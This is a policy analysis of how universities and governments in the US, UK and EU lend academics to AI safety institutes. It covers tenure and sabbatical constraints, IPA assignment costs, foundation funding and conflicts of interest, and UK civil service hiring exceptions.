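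These surveys don't cover law or computer science. Law schools may well value government experience when hiring, but tenure candidates still need articles. Computer scientists are better placed if the agency lets them publish, because an evaluation of an AI model can become a conference paper.

### How willingness changes with rank

The Federation of American Scientists' *Working with academics*, a primer for US agencies, describes what to expect from junior and senior faculty for five kinds of work.

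| Kind of work | Junior faculty | Senior faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | Cautious, since it may not count towards tenure | More willing |
| Study group convened by an agency | Selective, for the same reason | More willing |
| Joint research | Attracted by data and new partners, especially if they can publish | Interested if it fits their research |
| Placement of up to a year | Less interested, unless it helps with tenure | More interested |
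| Rotation of more than a year | Face more barriers and risks | Find it more feasible |

According to the primer, junior faculty lose interest as the work takes more time and yields fewer publications. This fits the timeline above, although the primer is practical advice and not a survey. It lists the risks of a long rotation for junior faculty, including lost research momentum, missed chances of promotion and weaker ties with mentors and colleagues. An agency that wants to work with assistant professors would do best to offer them data and a firm right to publish.

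The pattern depends on how an academic is funded. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people on soft money may struggle to leave a laboratory or a grant for a short placement but find a longer rotation easier to arrange, because their universities already expect outside funders to pay them. Long absences are harder for professors on hard money, because the university pays them to teach.

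A sabbatical frees professors from teaching, but sabbaticals are infrequent. If professors earn one year off after six years of service, about one in seven is on sabbatical at any time. A field with 70 suitable tenured professors would have about ten on sabbatical in a given year, most of whom would already have plans. The primer warns that agencies may need a long recruitment period to persuade people to spend a sabbatical in government. It recommends starting in June or January to fit the academic calendar.

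Application deadlines add to the delay. At Harvard, where only tenured professors get what the university calls a sabbatical, applications for leave in 2026–27 were due by 1 December 2025. A professor sought for a government vacancy that opened in March 2026 would have missed that deadline. If the next deadline also fell in December, the professor could not start a sabbatical until autumn 2027, about 18 months after the vacancy opened.

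Unpaid leave is the alternative, but it can delay the next sabbatical. At Stanford and the Harvard Chan School, time on unpaid leave does not count towards the service required for a sabbatical.

### Rob Reich's sabbatical

Reich had almost everything in his favour when he joined the US institute. He had no tenure decision ahead of him, and he had already built a record in AI governance at Stanford, where he had worked with computer scientists for seven or eight years. He had noticed students leaving the humanities and social sciences for computing, and worried that they learned little about the effects of technology on society. He taught a course on ethics, policy and technological change with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and a political scientist, and the course led to a book, *System Error*.

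Reich joined on the same day as Paul Christiano, who ran the technical work. At a staff retreat in the summer of 2024, someone thanked the 20 to 25 people present for giving up higher pay in industry. Reich replied that theirs was the better job, because they were working on the most important technology of the century in the legitimate institutions of a democratic government. That argument was easier for him to make than for a 30-year-old, since he had a Stanford post to go back to.

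Reich found the decision to leave hard. When he left in January 2025, he still had about eight months of sabbatical, as his full-time duties at Stanford were due to resume in September. He points out that most professors use a sabbatical for projects of their own choosing, whereas he had spent his so far immersed in the institute's work. He wanted the remaining months for his own projects, and he was also unsure about the institute's future.

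The case shows that an agency may get little time even from a willing, tenured expert. Stanford's rules did not force him out in January. A longer leave might have kept him, but only if Stanford had let him save some of his sabbatical for later.

### Postdocs and other researchers on fixed-term contracts

Postdocs have no tenure clock and often stand to gain financially from a government job, but they lack a post to return to. A university can hold a professor's job open for a year, whereas it can hold a postdoc's job open only until the contract ends. At Stanford Medicine, for example, unpaid leave for instructors and clinical teaching staff cannot extend past the end of a fixed-term appointment.

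Secondments exclude some researchers. The British science department, which includes UK AISI, offers a 12-month part-time secondment, but applicants must have an employment contract and be on their employer's payroll (DSIT, 2025), so a researcher between contracts cannot apply. The secondment is also for people in the middle or later part of their careers.

Academic hiring also follows a fixed timetable. American departments typically advertise in the autumn, interview in the winter and make offers for the following autumn. A postdoc who joins an agency in January 2027 and wants a university job by autumn 2028 has to apply in autumn 2027, with a gap of most of a year in their publication list. If they don't get a job, the next round starts a year later, when the gap is longer.

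For many postdocs, a government job is closer to a career change than a temporary break. That need not deter them, and it suits an agency that wants people to stay, but it is a much bigger drawback for those set on becoming professors. The safest time for them to enter government is after accepting a tenure-track job and before starting it, because departments will sometimes hold a post for a year and the tenure clock has not yet started.

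### Britain

British lecturers face no single vote that can end their careers, so a year away is less risky for them. Universities have also gained a reason to encourage policy work. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of research quality, affects how much public research money each university receives. In the 2029 round, "engagement and impact" will make up 25% of the assessment, according to *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026). This part of the assessment previously covered only impact, but it will now also consider how researchers build relationships with people such as policymakers.

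This helps a secondee most when the government work grows out of research done at the university. A political scientist whose published proposals shape British AI policy gives the university a much better case to present than one who spends a year running somebody else's tests. Even then, three-quarters of the assessment depends on other things, and the money goes to the university, while a separate panel decides on the lecturer's promotion.

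Secondments to British government departments are usually part-time, so that academics can keep researching and publishing. This may also spare their university department from finding a full replacement. The secondments last from three months to two years, according to a companion case study, the Institute for Government's *Government and academia*. A part-time secondment suits a policy question that takes months better than the testing of a new model, which may have to be finished within days. The Institute for Government also found that some secondments disappoint because the host has not agreed a work plan with the researcher or has nobody free to manage the secondment. Losing time this way is especially harmful to academics still building a career.

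### An assistant professor who went

Jonathan Mayer was an untenured assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton when he left to become the US Justice Department's first chief AI officer in January 2024. He committed to at least 12 months and planned to return, according to Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* (2024). He also led a new board that coordinated the department's use of AI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*.

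The move did not stop his promotion. Princeton University's staff directory entry, *Jonathan Mayer*, listed him as an associate professor while he was still on leave. He has since returned to the university at that rank, which normally carries tenure.

His case shows that a pre-tenure move can work, but few assistant professors have his advantages. He holds a law degree as well as a doctorate in computer science, and had already worked for a senator and for the Federal Communications Commission. His research is about law and technology, so colleagues could see its connection with the job. He finished his doctorate in 2018. If he started at Princeton soon afterwards, he left late in his tenure clock, rather than in year three or four, and had most of his research record in place. Assistant professors who went into government and were then denied tenure would be harder to find, because universities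 do not announce tenure denials.

### Remedies

Stopping the tenure clock is the cheapest remedy, and American universities already have experience with it. The share of four-year institutions with a tenure system that allowed it for family or health reasons rose from 17% in 2000 to 82.3% by 2022, according to the American Association of University Professors, or AAUP (2022). Extending it to government service would require a rule change more than new money. Carnegie Mellon's version is a good model because assistant professors know before they leave whether their clock will stop.

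A tenure-clock extension helps less if outside referees expect seven years of work from someone who has had six. The University of Waterloo's *Extension Clause to tenure Clock*, from Canada, gives departments a paragraph for their letters that tells referees to judge the candidate as if the usual period had applied.

The more serious objection is that stopping the tenure clock gives a professor back the year but not the students who found another supervisor, the grant that ended or the co-authors who moved on. If rebuilding takes six months, the professor in the timeline above has four and a half productive years, not five. Unfinished work in AI can also go out of date, since a test designed for one generation of models may be of little use a year later.

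Some universities accepted a version of this argument during the Covid-19 pandemic and gave assistant professors research time as well as tenure-clock extensions. Harvard guaranteed some of them an extra term of paid research leave if they applied for outside funding and did not get it, and let many teach one course fewer, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Research Leaves of Absence for Tenure-Track Faculty Members*. Stanford first offered a term free of teaching, then a choice between another such term and another year on the tenure clock. It also added research grants of up to $100,000, according to a news report reposted by PSU-AAUP, a faculty union.

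A term without teaching would suit people returning from government for the same reason. It costs the university more than an extension does, because someone else has to teach the courses. Agencies could limit the harm to visiting academics' research by giving them a day a week for it, or by agreeing at the start on one piece of work they may publish.

Another approach is to credit public service towards tenure. The California Code of Regulations' *Leave of Absence Without Pay* allows California State University to count up to a year of unpaid leave towards the service required for tenure, if the campus president considers the assignment valuable to the campus. The tenure file must also include an appraisal of the experience. Without it, the tenure clock would keep running during the leave, but the work would earn no credit.

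Credit for government work probably works best at universities that put more weight on teaching and service. At a research university, outside referees would still look mainly for publications, and a good report from an agency would be unlikely to make up for a missing article. A professor there would gain more from a stopped tenure clock and a term for research after returning.

Schemes for early-career researchers avoid the tenure problem by recruiting people before the tenure clock starts. In Britain, the public funder UKRI pays for policy fellowships for early- and mid-career researchers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists at various career stages in US agencies for a year. But a postdoc who takes one of these placements still needs a job when it ends. A fellowship that also paid for six more months at a university afterwards would give its holders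 time to publish and apply for posts.

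## Who pays for a researcher on loan

An academic on loan keeps the university post, but somebody still has to pay the salary and teach the courses. American agencies usually pay most or all of the salary, the European Commission normally leaves the university to pay it, and British departments negotiate each case. The university has to agree in all three systems, so how the costs are split affects whether the academic can go.

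### An IPA assignment from first contact to return

US agencies borrow academics through assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Congress passed the Act mainly to strengthen state and local government, but by 1975 most agencies were using it to bring in people from universities and non-profits, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). The Partnership is a non-profit that ran its own programme of such loans from 2021 to 2023.

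Most assignments begin with a personal contact. Agencies do not advertise them on USAJobs, the federal recruitment site, because a loan is an agreement between two organisations, not a job vacancy. Officials instead ask colleagues, write to people whose work they know, or post on social media. Scholars outside those networks may never hear of an opening.

The agency then writes a job description, chooses an equivalent federal grade and works out how much it can pay. It doesn't need a vacant post, which helps agencies that have work to do but no permission to hire.

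Both the academic and the lender must be eligible. The academic must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position, so someone who changes universities in September cannot start a loan before December. The career-position requirement may also exclude some researchers on temporary contracts. Universities, non-profits, state and local governments and federally funded research centres can lend staff, but companies cannot. Independent researchers have no employer to lend them.

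A think tank or other non-profit also needs certification. To get it, the organisation sends an agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws, the tax authority's letter confirming its non-profit status and a description of its work. Certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it, but an organisation cannot apply until it has a candidate. Universities, which the Act names as eligible lenders, do not need certification under federal regulations.

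An academic can join an agency by appointment or on detail. An appointee goes on the federal payroll at a federal salary. A detailee stays on the university's payroll, and the agency reimburses the university for an agreed share. Nearly all academics come on detail, which lets them keep a salary above the federal ceiling.

A written agreement, usually on a standard federal form, sets out the academic's duties, dates, salary and benefits, and each side's share of the cost. The academic signs first, then the university, then the office that wants the academic. The agency's personnel, finance and ethics offices approve the same copy one after another, so a delay in one holds up those after it.

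Federal guidance allows an agency to pay either relocation costs or a daily living allowance, but not both. An academic who leaves early may have to repay these expenses. American tax law generally treats living allowances as taxable income if the academic expects to be away for more than a year, so a two-year loan can leave the academic with less money than the agreement suggests.

An assignment can last up to two years, with one extension of up to two more. The extension goes through the same offices, though usually faster. After four years in a row, the academic must return to the university for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. The university must give the academic their old post back or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority.

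Either side can end the loan at any time, preferably with 30 days' notice. It ends automatically if the academic leaves the university. In *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 53 agreements. Some had ended early because the agency no longer needed the work, and others because the borrowed person had resigned or retired from the home organisation. None had ended for poor performance or misconduct.

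### Why the university's consent is a separate hurdle

Unlike a resignation, an IPA assignment needs the university's signature, and the university takes on an obligation by signing.

Caltech explains this obligation to its academic divisions in guidance on IPA agreements (2019). By signing an agreement, Caltech guarantees the academic a position when the loan ends. The division that supports the loan must pay any cost the agreement doesn't cover, including the cost of re-employing the academic. Caltech therefore tells divisions not to consider a loan for anyone whose funding may be uncertain when the loan ends.

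That advice disadvantages grant-funded researchers, even though they are otherwise easier to release for a long loan. If a research scientist's grant runs out during the loan, the division has promised a job it has no money to fund.

For professors on hard money, the main difficulty is teaching. The Partnership for Public Service tells candidates to plan several semesters of cover, before and after the placement. A department can usually find someone to teach introductory programming, but the professor who wants to leave may be the only one who can teach a seminar on AI regulation. The department also loses a doctoral supervisor and a committee member, and reimbursement does not replace either.

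In return, the university gets back an academic with contacts and knowledge of how an agency works, which may improve later research and teaching. But those benefits are delayed and spread across the university, while the head of department has to find someone to teach the academic's classes right away.

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, studied how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. One expert it interviewed said academics can struggle to persuade their universities to release them, even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice. A single interview is weak evidence of how often this happens. The institute adds that universities may be least willing to lend AI experts in a crisis, when the universities need them too, and could recall experts already on loan just as the government came to rely on them.

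GAO also lists reluctance to lose staff as an obstacle to IPA loans, but its evidence comes mostly from federal agencies that did not want to lend their own employees. No one knows how often universities refuse to lend staff, because a refusal leaves no agreement for an auditor to find.

### A budget for one year

Suppose a university pays a professor $150,000 for nine months. At the same monthly rate, a full year's salary is $200,000. If benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions add 30%, the total is $260,000. If the university covers 10% of that, it pays $26,000.

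The university also has to replace the professor's teaching. The table assumes four courses at $10,000 each, including benefits. The last column compares the university's spending with the $195,000 it would normally spend on the professor's nine-month salary and benefits.

| Agency's share | Agency pays | University pays towards the package | Replacement teaching | University's total | Compared with a normal year |
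|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $260,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $155,000 less |
| 90% | $234,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 | $66,000 | $129,000 less |
| None | $0 | $260,000 | $40,000 | $300,000 | $105,000 more |

A professor on hard money therefore costs the university less than usual when the agency pays all or most of the package. The university covers both the $26,000 share and the replacement teaching from a salary already in its budget. Under these assumptions, it breaks even if the agency pays about 40% of the package. If the university hires a full-time replacement at $80,000 plus benefits, the replacement costs $104,000 and the break-even share rises to 65%.

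Even if the university saves money, the department may have to pay the $40,000 for replacement teaching from its own funds if the dean's office keeps the unspent salary. An agency could avoid this by asking the university to state in the agreement that the savings will pay for the teaching.

When grants pay a researcher's salary, however, the university has no salary in its own budget to release. It cannot charge a research grant for time spent working for an agency, so the $26,000 is entirely new spending. A cost-sharing rule that looks modest for a law professor can therefore block the loan of a machine-learning researcher in a grant-funded laboratory.

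If the agency paid nothing, the university would probably pay only the usual nine months of salary. That would cost it $40,000 more than a normal year, and the professor would lose up to $50,000 in summer pay. If the professor was due a paid sabbatical anyway, the university would have paid most of the cost even without the loan. This is why the US institute paid nothing for Reich, who was on sabbatical.

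The agency also has housing and travel costs. In fiscal 2017 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, spent $3.1 million on living allowances, or about $19,000 for each of its IPA rotators. With an allowance of that size, an agency that paid for everything would spend about $279,000 on the professor in the example. CAISI's budget allows for roughly $250,000 per staff member, so a loan would give a small centre like it more staff for its money only if somebody else paid much of the cost.

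### What the National Science Foundation pays

The most detailed figures come from the NSF, which borrows far more academics than most agencies, though it is not an AI body. Its IPA rotators help decide which research to fund, and some run divisions. From 2008 to 2017, rotators accounted for about 12% of the NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018).

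The NSF does not cap rotators' salaries. In fiscal 2017, 63 of its 162 IPA rotators earned more than $187,000, the maximum pay for the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. Their pay averaged about $224,000, and the highest-paid earned about $311,000. Thirty-six of the 63 worked in the computing and engineering directorates.

A loan can therefore solve the pay problem in the fields where AI bodies most need people. Another 40 NSF rotators were temporary federal employees, whose salaries could not exceed the federal maximum for the job.

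The NSF's inspector general calculated that using researchers on loan, known as rotators, cost the agency $6.7 million more in fiscal 2012 than hiring permanent staff would have. Congress now requires the agency to justify in writing every rotator whose salary exceeds the executive maximum.

The NSF had long asked universities to contribute 15% of a loaned researcher's salary and benefits, but few paid the full amount. In fiscal 2017 it began requiring 10% on new agreements. A university that could not pay had to request a waiver, signed by a senior administrator, and explain the financial effect.

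The rule covered 55 rotators in its first year. For 54 of them, the home institution paid at least 10%, and 16 of those institutions paid more than that. The NSF waived the rule for the other, who worked at a federally funded research centre, because sharing the cost would not have saved the government money.

This suggests that many universities can afford 10%, but the count includes only loans that went ahead. It would miss any university that refused to lend anyone and any academic who gave up after talking to the dean. One rotator told GAO that the rule might deter small or publicly funded universities. The savings were modest at first because older agreements kept their terms. Universities' overall share of rotators' salaries and benefits rose only from about 7% to about 8%.

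The NSF considered capping salaries at levels between $185,000 and $240,000 but decided against it because a cap would have made recruiting in computing and engineering harder. It made smaller cuts instead. It stopped paying new rotators up to $10,000 a year for lost consulting income and limited them to 12 paid trips a year to their home universities. It kept the living allowance because it expected many rotators to leave without it.

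### Why other agencies borrow so few people

GAO's 2022 study covered the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. GAO chose them because they seemed likely to use IPA loans often. Even so, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020.

Officials gave several reasons:

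- Many managers did not know that the scheme existed.
- Some candidates for the Department of Energy turned down offers because of restrictions on what they could do afterwards.
- DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had its own limit on the salary it would reimburse ($181,500 in 2020), which officials called one of the most significant barriers.
- Some universities that worked with NASA had no money to share the cost.

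These are officials' opinions, and GAO did not measure how many loans each obstacle prevented. The reasons come only from agencies, so they are weak evidence of how universities see the same negotiations.

NASA's experience is the clearest evidence that a cost-sharing rule can deter universities from lending researchers. In 2008 NASA decided to reimburse no more than 90% of the cost of a researcher on loan. It dropped the rule two years later because most of the universities it worked with were not funded in a way that let them pay a share.

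NASA and the NSF asked universities for the same 10% and got very different results. One likely reason is that the NSF provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at American universities. A professor who has spent two years there choosing which projects to fund brings back knowledge that the whole university can use. Work at CAISI gives a university less help in winning grants, so CAISI should expect a response more like the one NASA got.

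The Department of Energy asked home organisations to pay 15% of the cost of a loan, as a goal rather than a requirement. In seven of the nine agreements that GAO examined, the home organisation paid at least that much, which saved the department an average of $33,000 per loan. The department paid the full cost of the other two. A flexible target like this suits AI bodies better than a fixed share, because they can get contributions from rich private universities without losing candidates from poorer ones.

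DARPA also exceeded its salary limit in two of its 11 agreements to match what the person earned at their home institution. In another, it persuaded the lending institution to pay the difference. Officials argued that losing such people could harm national security. A salary limit that managers can waive mainly adds delay and uncertainty for the candidate.

Part-time loans cost less and let the academic do some teaching. The Department of Energy borrowed one university researcher whose hours followed the academic calendar. It paid part of the salary during term, when the researcher supervised students and wrote grant proposals, and the full salary over the summer. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a GSA unit that tests whether government programmes work, has borrowed academics for between 5% and 100% of their time.

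*Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho et al., 2024), a Stanford study of the law and practice of IPA loans, reports that the GSA reimburses universities $175,000 a year for a senior academic and $125,000 for a junior one. That is $62 to $88 an hour, compared with an average of $239 for contractors doing similar evaluations. The contractors' rate probably includes office costs and profit, so the real saving is smaller. The GSA's rates may also leave universities with a large share to pay. If the $175,000 has to cover both salary and benefits, the university in the budget example would have to pay another $85,000.

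Nobody knows how many people the government borrows in total. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, keeps a database of the loans, but GAO found that it recorded fewer loans than the agencies themselves had counted. OPM disagreed with GAO's recommendation to collect complete figures.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the IPA for lending academics to government departments. The university, the department and the academic sign a secondment agreement, and the university normally continues to pay the salary. The department may reimburse all, part or none of it.

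A lecturer on a £60,000 salary costs the university about £77,000 a year at 2025–26 rates, because it also pays £8,250 in employer's National Insurance and £8,700 into the main university pension scheme. A secondment of two days a week would therefore cost about £31,000 a year.

The university may also have to add value-added tax. British tax law normally treats lending staff for a fee as a taxable service, which adds 20%, or about £6,000 in this example. Government departments can reclaim the tax on some services but not all, so the two sides need to settle this before agreeing a price.

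Because the academic stays on the university's payroll, income tax and pension membership continue as before. Travel to the department is generally free of income tax only if the academic expects to work there for no more than 24 months. A secondee would not automatically get UK AISI's technical allowance, because it is part of the salary the institute pays its employees. A lecturer earning £60,000 at a university could therefore spend a year at the institute on that salary, even though the institute might pay them £105,000 as an employee.

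Part-time secondments need less teaching cover, but the university can end up paying for time spent on government work. Lecturers with two jobs often work more than the agreed hours for the government and catch up on university work at the weekend.

When UKRI pays for a policy fellowship, much of the cost moves from the department to the research budget, which helps a host with no money for outside staff. But UKRI also chooses the timetable and the number of places, and an institute that suddenly needs a specialist cannot wait for the next competition.

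### The European Union

The EU AI Office can borrow people under the European Commission's rules for seconded national experts. The employer keeps paying the expert's salary and social security contributions, while the Commission normally pays a daily allowance for living costs. The Commission can also accept "cost-free" experts, to whom it pays no allowance.

A secondment lasts six months to two years and can normally be extended to a total of four years. The expert must have worked for the employer for at least a year beforehand, compared with 90 days for an IPA loan. Most experts come from national governments and other public bodies. As an exception, an independent university or research organisation can also lend an expert if it does not distribute profits.

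This system suits governments better than universities. A national ministry that pays for an official to spend two years in Brussels gets back someone who knows the Commission and its plans. A university gets a smaller benefit for the same money. If an academic earns €80,000 a year and employer contributions add 25%, the university pays €200,000 over two years for work it does not control. It also has to pay a replacement teacher.

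A wealthy university might accept those terms for a professor due a sabbatical, but is unlikely to for a researcher on a grant, since a grant for one project cannot normally pay for work at the Commission. National governments could reimburse universities, and would have a reason to if they wanted their own country's experts in the AI Office.

The Commission can instead hire an academic on a temporary contract and pay the salary itself. The academic then comes under the EU staff rules on tax and allowances, which do not cover seconded experts. The university still has to grant unpaid leave and hold the post open.

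Of the three systems, the American one burdens universities least, as long as the agency has money. The AI Office would probably borrow more academics if it could reimburse universities for their salaries, as American agencies do. That would require a change in the Commission's rules or a separate fund. Lecturers' salaries in much of Europe are low enough that a small fund could pay for several.

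### When a foundation pays

If neither the agency nor the university can pay, a charitable foundation sometimes does. Most federal agencies cannot accept gifts for this purpose without specific authority from Congress, so the foundation pays the organisation that lends the academic.

The foundation usually gives money to an intermediary, often a non-profit, which recruits candidates and handles the paperwork. The intermediary deducts a fee and, once the academic starts work, passes the rest to the university, which continues to pay the academic's salary. If the intermediary charged 10% on top of the $260,000 package in the budget example, the foundation would pay $286,000 and the agency would pay nothing.

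Some foundations choose a candidate, guarantee the funding and send the money directly to the university, which then has to manage the process without an intermediary. In either arrangement, the foundation usually initiates the placement. The Partnership for Public Service found that agencies could not successfully lobby foundations to pay for a particular person, and there is no central list of foundations willing to help. An AI institute with a good candidate but no money therefore cannot rely on foundation funding.

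The best-known AI case involves Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In December 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration in order to influence AI policy. Cui and colleagues recount that a non-profit that received his money paid the salaries of people on IPA loans. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, opened a review in January 2023 and demanded full public transparency because Schmidt had large investments in technology companies.

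Those posts have ended or are about to. The Biden administration left office in January 2025, and under the four-year limit, any assignment that was under way when Politico reported on them must end before 2027.

Not every AI loan uses outside money. Lynne Parker, who directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office until August 2022, was also on an IPA agreement. So was a DARPA AI programme manager whose project produced major advances in voice recognition, according to DARPA officials. Neither case shows donor involvement, and a ban on donor funding need not affect loans like these.

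A foundation can influence policy by deciding which subjects get an expert, so critics of donor funding do not need to show that anyone took orders from Schmidt. The Partnership reports that foundations pay for posts related to their own missions and sometimes suggest the candidate. If a donor pays for five people to work on catastrophic risks from AI and nobody pays for one to work on its effects on employment, the government will hear more about catastrophic risks, even if all five are honest. People on loan may also hope for a grant from the same donor later.

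Cui and colleagues reply that the practice is lawful and that existing rules limit the danger. Federal law generally forbids officials to take a salary from outside the government, but the IPA expressly allows the lending organization to pay. The main federal ethics laws apply to borrowed staff, many of whom have to disclose their finances. Congress, inspectors general and the press can examine the agreements. They add that without these loans, the government would often have no expert.

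A federal appeals court had ruled that the way Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was unconstitutional, and the same reasoning might have threatened arrangements in which outsiders pay for a researcher on loan to government. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2024, which removed most of this risk.

The reply is convincing on legality but less so on donor influence. Conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of the borrowed academic and the university that employs them, but not those of the university's donors. An academic could therefore work on a policy that affects a donor's investments without breaking that law. The public may not know who the donor is, because the agreement is between the agency and the university.

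An older case shows what can go wrong when the organisation paying the salary has business with the agency. In the 1990s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lent a manager to the Defense Department and paid the manager's salary after the first year. The manager directed $40.8 million of spending, including about $11 million for the laboratory. The department's inspector general found that officials had sought a waiver of the conflict-of-interest rules only after the manager had started work. The laboratory's interest was visible, but it is harder to spot the interest of a donor who pays through an intermediary.

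Cui and colleagues suggest closer supervision and more public reporting for senior people on loan, such as an official who leads a division, than for a researcher who analyses data. The same distinction makes sense for AI bodies. A donor could gain a great deal by paying for the person who drafts the rules on model releases, but little by paying for someone who measures how often a model gives dangerous advice.

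Disclosing every donor's name would end the secrecy, but donors would still choose the subject. To prevent that, several foundations could pay into a common fund and let the agency choose both the work and the candidate. Foundations might give less on those terms, since many give to advance a particular cause. An agency that used foundation money only for technical work, and paid its policy staff itself, would get some of the benefit with much less risk.

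Letting companies lend staff raises the same concern. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to consider allowing this for AI emergencies, because companies employ so many of the experts. The Defense Department already has a separate exchange scheme for the private sector. The institute accepts that companies could gain undue influence over the agencies that regulate them, and proposes time limits, reports to Congress and a ban on policy work by lent staff. A company that paid the salary of someone testing its own model would have a more direct interest in the result than any foundation, so the present exclusion of companies is worth keeping for routine testing.

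## Hiring speed, nationality, security vetting and conflicts of interest

Even when an academic wants a government post and the university agrees, government rules can delay or prevent the move. An IPA loan to a US agency typically takes three to six months from the first paperwork to the start date, and sometimes a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), an account by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment in Britain, of its work with UK AISI.

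### Hiring times and the academic year

Part of the delay comes from waiting for a series of signatures. Lawyers for the agency and the university also have to agree on terms, which can take a couple of weeks if the two institutions have not worked together before. Arranging a laptop, a building pass and access to files normally takes a few more weeks.

Delay is a bigger problem for academics than for most recruits, because departments plan their teaching well ahead. Suppose a department fixes its autumn courses in March and term starts in late August. If the agency begins the paperwork in March, it will normally finish between June and September. The department must either hire a replacement before it knows whether the professor is leaving, or wait and risk having nobody to teach. To give the department an answer by March, the agency would have to begin a six-month process the previous September,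 or a year-long process the previous March, 17 months before the professor starts work.

Direct appointment, for example under CAISI's "severe shortage" power, can be quicker. Schedule A, a group of rules for appointments outside normal competition, can take weeks. But Government Executive (2024) reported that when the Office of Personnel Management opened Schedule A to AI work in January 2024, it covered only jobs that support AI adoption, such as studying an agency's workforce, and not technical AI posts. That route may suit a political scientist better than a machine-learning researcher.

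### Class approvals at UK AISI

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions, and departments can make most exceptional appointments themselves for up to two years. They need the Commission's approval in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for a director, which was £97,000 when Owen wrote *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. Technical pay at UK AISI passes that figure at Level 5. The institute therefore needed outside approval to appoint senior specialists by exception, and they were also the people most likely to have other offers.

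In 2024 UK AISI asked the Commission for a faster way to hire, arguing that it had to build a team urgently and that other parts of government lacked the skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which give a department permission for a set number of exceptions of a defined kind before it knows whom it will appoint. The department can then hire without sending the Commission a separate case for each person.

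The Civil Service Commission limited the types of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. It started with a small number of posts, checked the institute's reports on how it had used them, and then raised the allowance. It also publishes the higher-paid appointments. Other organisations have since adopted the method, and the Commission issued ten class approvals in 2024–25.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at UK AISI over about six months of 2025, including research engineers, software engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. One appointee, Shahar Avin, had studied AI risk at the University of Cambridge. None of the job titles is for a lawyer or policy adviser, so class approvals, like the technical allowance, have mainly helped the institute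 hire technical staff.

The list shows that the institute used its new freedom, but not how much time it saved. Candidates expect hiring to take one week, and UK AISI may not achieve that, since few employers could fit all its steps into a week. Its technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute.

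Class approvals could also help academics on loan. The Commission counts every secondment as an exception, even if the department held an open competition. The salary threshold applies even when the university pays, so a well-paid professor could need the Commission's approval to work for the government. The Foreign Office has avoided separate requests by getting advance approval for a group of academics. The same list includes four professors whom the Foreign Office took on as senior research fellows for 24 months. UK AISI could use a similar approval to borrow scholars of law and politics.

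### The case for open competition

Open competition has been the rule in principle since the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which attacked the practice of giving government jobs to friends and relatives. Open competition gives people without contacts a chance and makes officials justify their choice. This matters in AI governance because the field is small and many of its members know one another. An institute that recruits mainly through its staff's acquaintances may hire able people who share the same assumptions about which risks matter.

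Departments can also come to rely on exceptions. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) examined 550 appointments that departments had made without the Commission's prior approval in July and August 2024. The Commission was largely satisfied, but some departments had not explained why they could not hold a competition or how they had found the person they appointed. Others had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. The Commission told departments to record these reasons, plan for a successor and consider conflicts of interest. The Commission's *Exceptions* reports that a follow-up check in December 2025 found that about half the departments had carried out the recommendations fully and the rest had done so in part.

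The civil servants' union FDA raised similar objections in *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development*, when the Commission let departments hire in bulk for Brexit. The new rules allowed terms of up to three years and salaries of up to £142,500 without specific approval. Permanent staff have reason to object if outsiders can get better-paid jobs without competing for them.

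The Commission rarely refuses exceptions. In 2024–25 it considered 461 requests, approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and rejected eight. This may be because departments submit only strong requests, or because the Commission checks them lightly.

Open competitions often favour insiders. In the competitions for senior posts that the Commission oversaw in 2024–25, 74% of the candidates judged good enough to appoint were already civil servants. Its auditors also found that some departments used criteria that disadvantaged outside candidates. An academic who has never written a civil service application may do worse than an official who knows the format, even if the academic knows more about AI.

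Class approvals are a reasonable compromise if the institute still advertises its posts and gives every applicant the same tests. Their weakness is the length of the appointments. The Commission says that exceptions should ideally be short and that departments should then fill the job through full competition, yet all 15 people on the UK AISI list received 24-month appointments. Urgency can justify skipping a competition for the first few months, but it is a poor reason to go two years without one.

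### Officials who cannot judge specialist candidates

A fast process helps only if the people running it can recognise a good candidate. Hiring managers in the US government often lack the knowledge to assess AI specialists, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The government has long contracted out much of its software work, so its personnel offices have little experience hiring for it. These offices are also often understaffed.

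Officials who cannot judge a candidate's work tend to rely on degrees and years of experience. In AI this can exclude good people, since some respected safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree. Academics have the degrees, but a personnel officer may not know that a paper at a selective computer science conference can count for more than a journal article, or that a law professor's work on product liability is relevant to testing AI models. A scholar who combines law and computing may not seem specialized enough for either a technical or a legal post.

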